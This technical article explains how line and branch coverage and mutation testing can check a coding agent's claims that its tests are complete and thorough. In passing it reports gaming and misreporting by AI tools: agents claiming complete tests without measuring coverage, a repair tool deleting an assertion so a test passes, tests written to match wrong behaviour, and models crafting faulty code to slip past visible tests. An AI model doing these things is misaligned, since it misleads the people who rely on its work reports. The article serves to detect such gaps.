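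For a function as small as `shipping_fee`, then, there may be little point in checking whether a model has understood which line follows which. It makes more sense to run the function and compare the values. The result covers only one model and the claims that fit the formal language, so it doesn't rule out rare mistakes.

It probably doesn't carry over to whole projects. Wang and colleagues' checking agent judged 13.5% of claims about existing code to be faulty. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models differed, the claims were broader and some of the agent's verdicts were wrong. But there is good reason to expect more errors in a large project. Liu and Gao's programs were small enough for the model to see all the code, whereas an agent in a large project has usually read only part of it and has to guess how the rest behaves.

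Looking up names would miss most of the faulty claims that Wang and colleagues confirmed, because only 11.3% referred to the wrong function, file or other object, or to one that didn't exist. Another 53.3% named the right one but misstated what it does. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a `validate` method to the settings for Redis, a data store, and reasoned that the program would call it when loading them. But the program validated only the top-level sections of its settings and never called the method. A test that loaded an invalid Redis setting would have refuted the claim.

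## What can branch coverage show about a claim that the code is tested?

A coverage tool can check the first claim in the shop agent's report, that every branch of `shipping_fee` is tested, if "tested" means only that the tests ran each branch.

### How a coverage tool counts

A coverage tool reads the source code and lists what it will count, such as the lines that can execute and the decisions that can go more than one way. It then runs the tests and records what executes. Many tools do this by instrumenting the program, which means inserting recording code at each point of interest. `coverage.py`, a widely used Python tool, instead registers a function that the interpreter calls each time a new line runs. When the tests finish, a coverage tool compares its record with its list to find what did not run.

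Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, give the usual formulas:

Line coverage = executed lines / executable lines × 100%

Branch coverage = executed branches / total branches × 100%

The two can differ even on a tiny function. Suppose the shop had no membership scheme:

```python
def simple_fee(total):
    fee = 5
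    if total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    return fee
```

A test with an order of 60 runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. But the condition is never false, so branch coverage is only 50%, and the test doesn't check what a small order costs. When branch measurement is on, `coverage.py` combines lines and branches in its overall percentage. Here it would print 86% (five lines and one branch, out of five lines and two branches), so anyone checking a claim about branches should look at the branch counts.

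Condition coverage requires each condition in a decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one. For example, the decision `member and fee > 0` has two conditions, `member` and `fee > 0`.

### The shipping tests score 100%

The original `shipping_fee` has two decisions and therefore four branches:

| Branch | Order of 60, not a member | Order of 20, member |
|---|---|---|
| `total >= 50` is true | ran | |
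| `total >= 50` is false | | ran |
| `member and fee > 0` is true | | ran |
| `member and fee > 0` is false | ran | |

All four ran, so branch coverage is 4/4, or 100%, and the tool does not refute the agent's claim. Line coverage is also 100%.

Condition coverage is lower, at 83%, because the tests produce only five of the six condition outcomes. Python stops evaluating an `and` as soon as the left side is false, so it never checks `fee > 0` for the non-member's order, and `fee > 0` is true for the member's order. Neither test covers a member whose delivery is already free. If the agent had written only `if member:`, both tests would still pass with 100% branch coverage, but the function would charge a member −2 for an order of 60. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition can change the decision's outcome on its own.

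The tests also omit the shop's simplest case, a non-member with a small order who pays the full 5. Each branch that this order would take has run, but in different tests. A path is the sequence of branches that one run takes. `shipping_fee` has three possible paths, and the tests run two of them.

The tests check little, even on the paths they run. Only the weak `is not None` test runs the free-delivery branch, so a wrong fee there would go unnoticed. Deleting both assertions would leave coverage at 100%. The percentage also can't show whether the tests include the exact threshold, because orders of 50 and 60 take the same branches.

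### What an unexecuted branch refutes

If the agent had delivered only the test with the order of 60, the tool would list two branches that never ran. Either one would disprove the claim that "every branch is tested".

An unexecuted branch can refute an agent's claim that "I ran this path" if the branch is on the path and the coverage record comes from the run the agent means. The agent may have tried the path with a one-off command outside the test suite, and then the suite's coverage can't confirm or refute the claim. Even a record showing that every branch on the path was executed doesn't confirm the claim, because different tests or runs may have executed different branches. Confirming it requires a separate record for each test or run.

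Agents often don't measure coverage. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 runs in which Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote tests for 225 projects. In 376 of the runs (55.7%), the records showed no attempt to measure coverage. Codex ran the tests and repaired them, which established whether they passed but not what they missed. In 103 runs, it had left relevant code unread or knowingly omitted something it should have tested. The study doesn't report how often Codex went on to claim that its tests were complete, but any such claim in those 376 runs would have been made without measuring coverage.

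A test that runs a branch and then fails because its expected value is wrong can still add to coverage, as Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*. Pasternak and colleagues count only the lines that passing tests run, which is the better rule for checking a work report.

### What belongs in the denominator

A coverage percentage depends on what the tool counts as well as on what the tests run. Ferenczi, Bessonov and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration*, use a formula that makes this explicit. In simpler notation, it is:

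Branch coverage = |R ∩ (U \ I)| / |U \ I|

Branch coverage is the percentage of branches that the tests ran, out of those the tool listed and nobody excluded. If the tests run 8 of 10 branches, coverage is 80%. Excluding the other two raises it to 100% without any new tests. In `coverage.py`, the comment `# pragma: no cover` excludes a piece of code, so a checker should look for exclusions that the agent added.

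The choice of which files to measure can matter more. By default, `coverage.py` reports only on files that the program loads during the run. If the shop also has a refunds file with 12 branches and no test loads it, the report shows 4 of 4 branches, or 100%. Telling the tool to include the whole project changes the result to 4 of 16, or 25%. Including code that another program generated can also lower the percentage, because that code may contain thousands of branches that the project never uses. Leaving it out is often reasonable, but not if that code is what the agent delivered.

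Branch coverage can also miss a decision written on a single line. `coverage.py` detects branches as jumps from one line to another, so it finds none in `fee = 0 if total >= 50 else 5`. If the agent had written the free-delivery rule that way, `coverage.py` would count only two branches in the function, and two small orders could reach 100% branch coverage without testing free delivery.

Some branches can't run at all. Suppose the agent adds a safety check before the last line of `shipping_fee`:

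```python
    if fee < 0:
        fee = 0
```

The fee is always 0, 3 or 5 at that point, so the condition is never true. The function now has six branches, but at most five can run, so the best possible score is 83%. Taken literally, the claim "every branch is tested" is false, and no test could make it true. Someone could fairly exclude the impossible branch, but only after working out why it is impossible.

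Studies of coverage also have to decide how to count test suites that don't run. Al-Ahmad and colleagues left them out. In one of their setups, DeepSeek Reasoner's tests averaged 85% branch coverage, but only 7 of its 100 test suites qualified for that average. Counting the other 93 as zero would reduce it to about 6%. Pasternak and colleagues do count suites that never run as zero.

Coverage of the changed lines can reveal an untested change that barely affects coverage of the whole project. Suppose a project has 10,000 lines, of which the tests run 9,000, and an agent adds 10 lines without testing any of them. Project coverage falls from 90% to 89.9%, which is easy to miss, but coverage of the changed lines is 0%, which refutes the claim "I tested my change". Even 100% coverage of the changed lines wouldn't show that the change is safe, because untested code elsewhere may depend on it.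 The measure also doesn't apply to a deletion, such as the removal of `legacy_fee`, because there are no new lines to cover.

### Coverage of tests that models write

How much of the code a model's tests reach depends heavily on the code being tested. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 12 open models to write five tests for each of 3,909 Python functions from public projects. They chose functions with many decision points and excluded any whose tests they found in a large public collection of code, since a model might have memorised those tests. The models, from the CodeLlama, Seed-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-4 families, had at most 33 billion parameters. The models also wrote tests for TestEval, a set of 210 programming puzzles.

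| Average over 12 models, five tests each | Real-world functions | Programming puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 12.57% | 51.93% |
| Line coverage | 45.10% | 92.18% |
| Branch coverage | 30.22% | 82.04% |
| Mutation score | 40.21% | 49.69% |

The paper's abstract gives the accuracy on real-world functions as 41.32%, but that can't be the average of the results the paper reports for each model, which range from 6.56% to 21.64% and average 12.57%.

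Failing tests must have contributed to the coverage figures. When each model wrote one test per function, 12.69% of the tests were correct, yet average line coverage was 36.22%. If only correct tests had counted, the average could not have exceeded 12.69%, because every function without a correct test would have scored zero. The mutation score is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues count a mutant as killed only when a test passes on the original function and fails on the mutant, but the score for a single test was 20.32%, which is also above the share of correct tests.

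The five-test limit partly explains the low branch coverage, since a function with ten or more decisions may need many more tests. But coverage was still below 60% for every model after 20 tests.

These models are well behind current ones. Al-Ahmad and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek and Claude 4.6 models on 100 curated Python classes. Among the suites that ran, average branch coverage was between 79.7% and 95.3%, depending on the model and prompt, and the median was 100% in every setup. Pasternak and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and Cursor 240 real projects in Python, C++ and Rust, removed the human-written tests and asked for new ones. On average, all three agents' suites had higher line coverage than the human-written suites. Claude Code achieved this mainly by writing over seven times as many tests. Its tests covered an average of 2.2 lines each, compared with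 8.5 for human-written tests.

A high coverage figure from a current agent is plausible, but the code its tests miss may matter more than the percentage. Shi and colleagues studied tests that GPT-5.4 and three other models wrote for 895 complex Java functions. The tests used a null value (Java's marker for a missing object) in only 34.8% of the cases where one was relevant, and a negative number in only 23.8%. They averaged 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for reaching `catch` blocks, the code that handles errors, and detecting changes to them. An agent's tests could reach 90% branch coverage and still miss most of the error handling.

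### The 833 branches left over

Ferenczi and colleagues' migration study used coverage as a record of what nobody checked. The team, at American Express, used coding agents to help move a 33,429-line program from COBOL, an old business language, to Java. They had no test data, so the agents built 849 test cases, each with starting values and a list of replies from outside systems such as databases. A case counted towards coverage only if the COBOL program behaved the same way when the researchers' software reran the case from a fresh start.

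The certified cases exercised 2,973 of the COBOL program's 3,806 branches, or 78.1%. The Java program matched the COBOL program on everything the researchers compared in all 849 cases. An agent could truthfully report 100% agreement, but that result provides no evidence about the other 833 branches.

Ferenczi and colleagues say that these branches may be reachable. They stopped adding cases after the tests had entered 95% of the program's paragraphs, which are named blocks of COBOL code. Of the 833 branches, 355 had run during an earlier search that tried parts of the program in isolation, but no certified run had reached them from the program's entry point. The other 478 ran in neither the search nor the certified runs.

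Coverage also grew more slowly as cases were added. The first 50 cases reached 47.8% of the branches, the first 400 reached 68.3%, and the last 449 added less than ten percentage points. Coverage was highest for one kind of loop (92.2%) and lowest for conditional handlers (71.4%), which deal with conditions such as a failed operation. The researchers certified only runs that ended successfully, so they excluded error scenarios.

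The researchers instrumented five kinds of decision and acknowledge that the list may be incomplete, so the program may have more than 3,806 branches. The 78.1% figure is branch coverage of the COBOL source, not of the Java code they delivered, because the COBOL branches have no exact counterparts in the Java. The program is confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the count.

The researchers planted 450 defects in the Java code, one at a time, to see how many the tests would catch. The tests reached 379 of them and detected 206 of those, or 54%. They caught every deleted file write and every deleted paragraph call that they reached, but none of the 35 changes to rounding or precision. The tests ran the rounding code, but they rarely used amounts close enough to a boundary for a different rounding rule to change the result.

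## What does mutation testing show about a claim that the tests are thorough?

The second claim in the shop agent's report is that the tests would catch a mistake in the fee rules. Branch coverage can't refute this, because a test can run a line without checking the result. Mutation testing deliberately adds mistakes to the code and records whether the tests fail, much as the American Express team did when it planted defects in its Java program.

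### How a mutation tool works

A mutation tool starts with a program and its tests, and takes these steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program. If a test fails, fix it or leave it out, because it would also fail on the mutants and seem to kill them.
2. Create the mutants with mutation operators, which are rules for small changes such as replacing `>` with `>=`, swapping `and` for `or`, or adding 1 to a number. Each mutant contains one change.
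3. Run the tests on each mutant. If a test fails, record the mutant as killed and move on to the next one. If every test passes, record that it survived.
4. List the survivors, with the line and the change in each, and calculate the mutation score.

To kill a mutant, a test must run the changed code, and the change must alter the program's state, for instance by giving a variable a different value. The test must then detect the difference, usually through an assertion that checks a result the change affected.

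A test that fails at random can seem to kill a mutant it never detected. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) guarded against this by running each new test twice on the original program, but a test that fails a third of the time still has a 44% chance of passing both runs.

### Seven mistakes in the shipping fee

Here is the agent's function again:

```python
def shipping_fee(total, member):
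    fee = 5
    if total >= 50:
        fee = 0
    if member and fee > 0:
        fee = fee - 2
    return fee
```

The agent's first test checks only that the function returns something other than `None` for an order of 60 from a non-member. The second checks that the fee is 3 for an order of 20 from a member. The table shows what seven mutants return for those two orders.

| Mutant | Original code | Changed to | Order of 60, non-member | Order of 20, member | Result |
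|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | | | 0 | 3 | Both tests pass |
| 1 | `total >= 50` | `total > 50` | 0 | 3 | Survives |
| 2 | `fee = 0` | `fee = 1` | 1 | 3 | Survives |
| 3 | `member and fee > 0` | `member or fee > 0` | 0 | 3 | Survives |
| 4 | `fee - 2` | `fee + 2` | 0 | 7 | Killed |
| 5 | `fee > 0` | `fee >= 0` | 0 | 3 | Survives |
| 6 | `fee = 5` | `fee = 6` | 0 | 4 | Killed |
| 7 | `fee > 0` | `fee != 0` | 0 | 3 | Survives (equivalent) |

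No test could kill mutant 7, because `fee` is always 0 or 5 when the program reaches that condition, and `fee > 0` and `fee != 0` give the same answer for both values. The mutation score is 2/7 (29%) of all mutants, or 2/6 (33%) if mutant 7 is excluded as equivalent. The same two tests had 100% branch coverage.

Mutant 2 alone refutes the agent's claim, because it charges 1 for deliveries that should be free and both tests still pass. The first test runs the faulty line and gets the wrong fee, but its assertion passes for any number. Mutants 1, 3 and 5 survive because they behave like the original for the two orders in the tests. Neither test includes an order of exactly 50, or a member whose delivery is already free.

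Three more tests fill the gaps:

```python
assert shipping_fee(50, False) == 0
assert shipping_fee(20, False) == 5
assert shipping_fee(60, True) == 0
```

| Mutant | Order of 50, non-member (expected 0) | Order of 20, non-member (expected 5) | Order of 60, member (expected 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5** | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | **1** | 5 | **−1** |
| 3 | 0 | **3** | **−2** |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | **−2** |

Each of the four mutants now returns at least one wrong fee (in bold), so the score is 6/6, excluding the equivalent mutant. Branch coverage is still 100%.

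The new test with an order of 20 isn't needed for that score, because the other two kill all four mutants. But it is the only one of the five that would fail if the agent had forgotten to check membership and given everyone the discount, a mistake that wasn't among the seven. All five tests would still pass if free delivery started at 49, since none of them uses an order between 20 and 50. A perfect score shows that the tests catch every mistake on the list, and a different list might have given a lower score.

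If an agent says only that its tests are "thorough", a score of 33% doesn't strictly refute the claim, because the agent never said how many mistakes the tests should catch. Someone has to set a threshold before running the tool. The shop agent's claim was more definite, so it needs no threshold.

### Why the mistakes are so small

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward observed in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more complex ones too. They called this the coupling effect. The case for mutations as small as replacing `>=` with `>`, which may seem unlike real bugs, goes back to this observation.

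Mutation testing also assumes that a program by a competent programmer is either correct or close to a correct one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) call this the competent programmer hypothesis in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*. If it holds, tests that rule out all the nearby alternatives are good evidence that the program is right.

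Budd and colleagues proved a version of the coupling effect for decision tables, simple programs that list combinations of yes/no conditions and the actions to take for each. Tests that kill every mutant of a table also distinguish it from every other table with the same conditions and actions, under certain assumptions, including that no two rules in a table lead to the same actions.

They also showed that the result can fail without that assumption. For example, one table with four conditions performs an action if the first and third conditions have the same truth value, and another performs it if the second and fourth do. Together, eight of the 16 possible inputs kill every mutant of the first table, yet the two tables give the same result on all eight and different results on the other eight.

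The competent programmer hypothesis may be the weaker assumption for coding agents. An agent that misunderstands its task can write tidy code that does the wrong thing, as with the list that was supposed to scroll endlessly but got a "Load more" button. Swapping an operator doesn't turn the button into endless scrolling, so tests could kill every mutant of the button's code and still miss the mistake.

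### Mutants that behave like the original

Each equivalent mutant in the count lowers the score without revealing a weakness in the tests. The change from `fee > 0` to `fee != 0` is a common example. *Mutation testing for the agentic era* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, includes a case where the same change has no effect because the variable has a type that can't be negative. Equivalence depends on the surrounding code, so a test might be able to kill mutant 7 if the agent later added a discount that could push the fee below zero.

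For `shipping_fee`, a program could compare mutant 7 with the original on all 20,002 possible calls. This wouldn't require knowing the correct fee, only checking whether the two results match. With larger programs, one input that gives different results proves that a mutant isn't equivalent, but failing to find such an input doesn't prove that it is. No program can decide equivalence for every mutant. Language models can also judge equivalence, and a later section covers how well they do.

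Researchers disagree about how much equivalent mutants matter. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants are equivalent. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats the share as negligible and leaves equivalent mutants in the count. If tests kill 80 of 100 mutants and 5 of the survivors are equivalent, the score without those 5 is 80/95, or 84%. If all 20 survivors are equivalent, the tests have killed every mutant they could, and the reported score of 80% should be 100%.

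Wang, Deng and colleagues do remove mutants that don't compile and mutants that duplicate the original or each other. Their score is:

Mutation score = |K| / |C − D|

K is the set of killed mutants, C the mutants that compile and D the duplicates. Removing mutants that can't run changes the score noticeably. In one of Kiele and colleagues' experiments, `mutmut`, a widely used Python tool, produced 2,841 mutants, of which 1,063 didn't compile or ran out of time. The basic tests killed 1,473 of the remaining 1,778, or 83%. Counting the 1,063 as killed would raise the score to 89%.

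### Full coverage and a score of 4%

In the shipping example, two tests with full branch coverage killed a third of the non-equivalent mutants. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model's tests for one small Java function had 100% line and branch coverage but a mutation score of 4%.

A function that checks dates illustrates what the model's tests tend to miss. To reject impossible days in April, the function checks whether `day < 1`. A mutant changes this to `day <= 1`, so it wrongly rejects April 1. Only a test with April 1 can kill that mutant, but the model often tested day 0, which both versions reject, or days well inside the month, which both accept.

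Wang, Xu and colleagues built MutGen, a system that includes the mutants not yet killed in its prompt to a model, Llama-3.3 70B, and asks for tests that kill them. They tried it on 204 Java functions: 104 from HumanEval-Java, a set of short programming exercises, and 100 solutions to harder puzzles from the LeetCode website. On the LeetCode functions, they compared it with a plain prompt to the same model and with EvoSuite, an older program that searches for tests with high coverage:

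| Method | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSuite | 98.9% | 58.9% |
| Plain prompt | 92.7% | 69.9% |
| MutGen | 94.8% | 89.1% |

EvoSuite had the highest coverage and the lowest mutation score. On the HumanEval-Java functions, the mutation scores were 89.5% for MutGen, 77.9% for the plain prompt and 69.5% for EvoSuite. The 4% case was therefore far from typical, even for a plain prompt. After four rounds, MutGen's tests had killed 93.3% of the HumanEval-Java mutants and 94.7% of the LeetCode ones.

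The mutants don't account for all of MutGen's advantage. The system also replaces the comments in the code with a short summary, because comments sometimes misled the model. When Wang, Xu and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the summary hurt performance most. The functions were short and self-contained, and the researchers excluded those on which both MutGen and EvoSuite scored 100%.

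Some mistakes were much harder to catch than others. On HumanEval-Java, MutGen's final tests killed 97.5% of the mutants that reversed a condition, but only 18 of the 26 that deleted a call to a function that returns nothing. Such a function works by changing something else, for instance by adding an entry to a list, so a test that checks only the value returned by the code being tested may still pass when the call is gone.

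### How current agents' tests score

Current agents can write many valid tests that still miss many mistakes. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) asked agents to write test suites from specifications. Most had validity scores between 88% and 96%, but the best mutation score was 55.5%, from Claude Opus 5. It took an average of 37 minutes and $10.56 per task. No other agent reached 40% in the main comparison. In a separate comparison, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting raised the mutation score from 31.3% to 46.5% and the cost from $0.45 to $2.40.

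In some comparisons, human tests don't do much better than agents' tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, the average mutation scores were 75.2% for Claude Code, 64.7% for Cursor, 54.6% for Codex and 56.6% for human developers. Codex's tests covered slightly more lines than the human tests (75.5% against 73.0%) but killed slightly fewer mutants. The human suites killed far more mutants per test, an average of 3.43 compared with 0.24 for Claude Code. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) compared Claude's tests with two human-written collections using four methods, two of them forms of mutation testing, and found them broadly comparable on all four.

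These scores can't be ranked across studies, because each study used different programs and mutants. They do suggest that the claim "the tests would catch any mistake" is usually false, whoever wrote the tests. Scores can also vary widely between runs of the same model. When Otterson had Claude Sonnet 5 write tests for the same module five times, the suites killed 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants. An agent's average benchmark score is therefore little help in checking a single work report.

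### Mutants written to get past the tests

Unlike rule-based tools, which make the same kinds of change in every program, a language model can make changes that depend on what the code means. In an example from Wang, Deng and colleagues, a model changed a line of charting code to count a dataset's columns instead of its rows. A person could easily make that mistake, but no general rule about operators would produce it. Their system, SMART, gives the model examples of similar real bugs. About 10% of its mutants still failed to compile.

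Kiele and colleagues went further by showing the model the tests. For each of 164 short Python problems, they gave it the problem, a correct solution and the basic tests (about eight per problem), and asked it to write one faulty version that would pass those tests. They then used a test set about 80 times the size to check whether the version was really faulty.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro could see the tests, it wrote a faulty version that passed the basic tests but failed the larger set for 144 of the 164 problems (87.8%). When it couldn't see them, it succeeded on only 12.2%, mostly because the basic tests caught its mistakes. Only 4.4% of `mutmut`'s mutants passed the basic tests and failed the larger set. These percentages somewhat overstate the model's advantage, because `mutmut` made many more attempts and its 4.4% amounts to 126 faulty versions, close to the model's 144. But finding those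 126 required running all 2,841 mutants. A smaller model, GPT 5.1 Codex Mini, took an average of 36.6 seconds for each confirmed fault, compared with 54.0 seconds for `mutmut`.

A real project has no larger set of tests to confirm the fault. One researcher examined 65 mutants that had passed even the larger tests, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated from these problems and a second set. The researcher judged 49 to be real faults, 9 to be equivalent to the original and 7 to depend on an ambiguity in the problem. Most of these survivors were therefore worth looking at, though nobody else checked the judgements.

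A model shown the shop's two tests could change the code so that it charges 500 for delivery that should be free. The tests would still pass, so the agent's claim that they are thorough would be false. A different run might produce a different mutant, but the model is needed only to find the counterexample. Once someone has saved the faulty version, anyone can run the tests on it and get the same result. The model's success rate shouldn't be used as a mutation score, because it depends on how good the model is at finding gaps as well as on how many gaps there are.

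### Giving the survivors back to an agent

A surviving mutant is useful feedback for an agent because it shows a specific change that the tests fail to catch. Otterson had one model write tests for a Python module, ran `mutmut`, then gave the surviving mutants to a second model and asked it to write tests that kill them. The process stopped after four rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row killed no new mutants. A new test counted only if it passed on the original program.

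Otterson measured the effect by saving the first set of tests and starting each continuation from those files. The added rounds killed an average of 78% of the surviving mutants, with a 95% interval from 59% to 94%. The interval is wide because the experiment covered only four modules, with five sets of starting tests for each. The study is a preprint by a single author, who had an AI assistant draft the text.

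Feedback from surviving mutants also improved the tests for large software systems. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, reports that its original tests killed 1,031 of 1,688 mutants (61.08%). Codex and Claude Code then received the surviving mutants and wrote more tests, and the combined tests killed 1,620 (95.97%).

Mutation feedback can also protect existing tests. *MuMuTestUp* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a change to a program for handling Wikidata entries made one test's expected value out of date. An earlier repair tool made the test pass by deleting the comparison, leaving a comment that further assertions might be needed. The test still called the same function, so coverage of that function would not have revealed the deletion. The MuMuTestUp tool, which turns each surviving mutant into an instruction for strengthening an assertion,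 kept the comparison and updated the expected value.

An agent can kill a mutant by writing a test that expects whatever the program currently does, even if that behavior is wrong. Trail of Bits gives the example of a condition `priority >= 2` and a mutant `priority > 2`. A test that requires action at priority 2 kills the mutant, but the original condition may have been the bug. Similarly, if the shop had asked for free delivery on orders *over* 50, mutant 1 would be the correct program, and the test `shipping_fee(50, False) == 0` would make the mistake harder to fix.

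MutGen carries this risk. When one of its new tests fails because the expected value differs from the program's output, it instructs the model to replace the expected value with the output. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the original code is correct. That may be reasonable when protecting old code from future changes, but it is the wrong assumption for checking whether code an agent has just written works. *LoLBench* used a better rule, requiring each added test to check an outcome stated in the feature's written proposal.

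An agent that has seen the surviving mutants can also write tests that catch those and little else. A fairer check would score the tests on mutants held back from the agent, or on new ones of a different kind. For the shop's five tests, a mutant with a threshold of 49 would be enough.

Someone other than the agent should run the final check. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) argues that checking tests with deliberate mistakes is especially important when the same agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges whether the tests are good enough.

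The mutation testing setup also needs to be checked. In Otterson's study, one software failure made it look as if every mutant had survived, and another kept newly written tests from running. Otterson added a trial run with a mistake that the tests were bound to catch, so if the tests miss it, the setup is broken. But a score of zero can be accurate. In one of Otterson's projects, the existing tests killed none of 255 mutants because no test loaded the module.

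### What a run costs

In the worst case, mutation testing runs the whole test suite once for every mutant:

Time ≈ number of mutants × time to run the tests

Trail of Bits gives the example of running a five-minute test suite on each of 1,000 mutants, which takes 83 hours. Killed mutants may take less time because the tool can stop at the first failing test, but a surviving mutant always needs the full run. A weak test suite therefore takes longer to assess than a strong one of the same length.

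Some ways to shorten a mutation testing run lose little information. A tool can skip tests that never run the changed line, since they can't kill the mutant. Trail of Bits recommends running a fast, relevant group of tests first and using the full suite only on mutants that survive it. Its tools can also start with drastic changes, such as replacing a statement with an error or removing a line. If the tests still pass with a line removed, there is little point in trying every subtler change to it. Several mutants can run at once, but each needs its own copy of the project so that the changes don't interfere.

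To check a claim about an agent's own change, the tool can mutate only the lines or functions that the agent edited. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) did this for 271 agent patches on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests. The tests that the agents added or edited killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants in the patched code. The old versions of the same test files killed 45.6%, so the agents' tests were an improvement, but nearly a third of the mutants survived them. Like coverage of changed lines, this method can't assess a pure deletion, such as the removal of `legacy_fee`.

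Another way to save time is to test a random sample of the mutants. *Evaluating Random Mutant Selection at Class-Level in Projects with Non-Adequate Test Suites* (2016) traces the idea to the doctoral theses of Acree and Budd, two early researchers in the field. If *n* is the number of sampled mutants and *p* is the share killed, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 400 mutants and a score of 80%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or about 4 percentage points, so the score for the full set is probably between 76% and 84%. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of mutants, so 400 are enough for this precision whether the project has 10,000 or a million. If it has only 1,000, the margin is smaller, about 3 points.

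The time available may determine the sample size. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) planned for mutation testing to run once a week, over the weekend. At five minutes per mutant, 400 mutants take about 33 hours, which fits in a weekend. The sample must be random for the margin of error to apply, since the first 400 mutants might cover only a few files.

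A random sample of mutants can estimate the score well but miss rare survivors. If 10 of 1,000 mutants survive, a random sample of 200 has about an 11% chance of including none of them. Refuting a claim that the tests would catch any mistake can take much less time than measuring the score, because the search can stop at the first survivor that someone confirms is a real fault. If a fifth of the mutants are faults that the tests miss, finding one takes about five random attempts on average, or less than half an hour with the five-minute test suite.

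## Do high coverage and mutation scores mean that tests catch real bugs?

One unexecuted branch or surviving mutant can refute an agent's claim about its tests, but a high score is harder to interpret, because mutants are artificial mistakes and coverage doesn't measure whether tests detect mistakes. To learn how well the scores predict whether tests catch real bugs, researchers take bugs that developers have already fixed and check whether test suites with higher scores catch more of them.

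Studies of this question usually report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson's *r* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and Kendall's *τ* compares only their rankings. Several of the studies use a scale on which a correlation below 0.4 is weak, 0.4 to 0.7 is moderate, and above 0.7 is strong.

### Do mutants resemble real bugs?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 bugs from five Java programs. The collection, called Defects4J, is the basis of most later work on the question. They built pairs of test suites from the developers' own tests, and the suites in each pair differed only in the test that exposed the bug. If mutants are a fair substitute for real bugs, the suite with that test should also kill more mutants.

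For 73% of the bugs, the test that exposed the bug also killed additional mutants, but for the other 95 it did not. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation operators could deal with 32 of these, but they found no suitable operator for the remaining 63. In most of those, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it. One of the others was a check for whether either of two numbers was zero, written as `u * v == 0`. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 overflows to 0, so the check can succeed when neither number is zero.

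Even real bugs that had matching mutants had few of them. A test that exposed a bug without running any new statements killed only two more mutants on average. In a project with 1,000 mutants, that would raise the score by 0.2 percentage points. Two suites with almost the same score can therefore differ in whether they catch a serious bug.

Just and colleagues measured the correlation between mutation score and bug detection across 35,141 test suites, which automatic tools had generated from the fixed code. Suites with higher mutation scores were more likely to catch the bug, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. In four of the five programs, it was significantly stronger than the correlation between statement coverage and bug detection.

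### How the number of tests can create a correlation

A suite with more tests tends to cover more code, kill more mutants and catch more bugs. Coverage can therefore seem to predict bug detection even when it provides no information beyond the number of tests.

Suppose that each test has an independent one in 20 chance of catching a certain bug, however much code it runs. A suite of 3 tests catches the bug 14% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>), and a suite of 30 catches it 79% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>). Here are 400 imaginary suites:

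| Tests in the suite | Coverage | Suites that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 14 of 100 |
| 3 | 50% | 14 of 100 |
| 30 | 70% | 79 of 100 |
| 30 | 90% | 79 of 100 |

Over all 400 suites, the correlation between coverage and catching the bug is 0.58. Among suites of the same size, it is zero.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested whether suite size explains the correlation between coverage and mutants killed. They drew 31,000 random suites, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. For Joda Time, a date and time library, the correlation (Kendall's *τ*) was at least 0.80 when they ignored suite size, but almost zero among suites of the same size. Coverage was still informative for some programs. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, the correlation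 with the share of all mutants killed fell only from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the suite size and type of coverage. They recommend using coverage to find code that needs more tests, but not as a target.

Their study judged test suites by the mutants they detected. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues applied the same idea to real bugs in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), using 231 from Defects4J and 68 from four C programs. They drew suites from a pool of developer-written and automatically generated tests. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and bug detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they were roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

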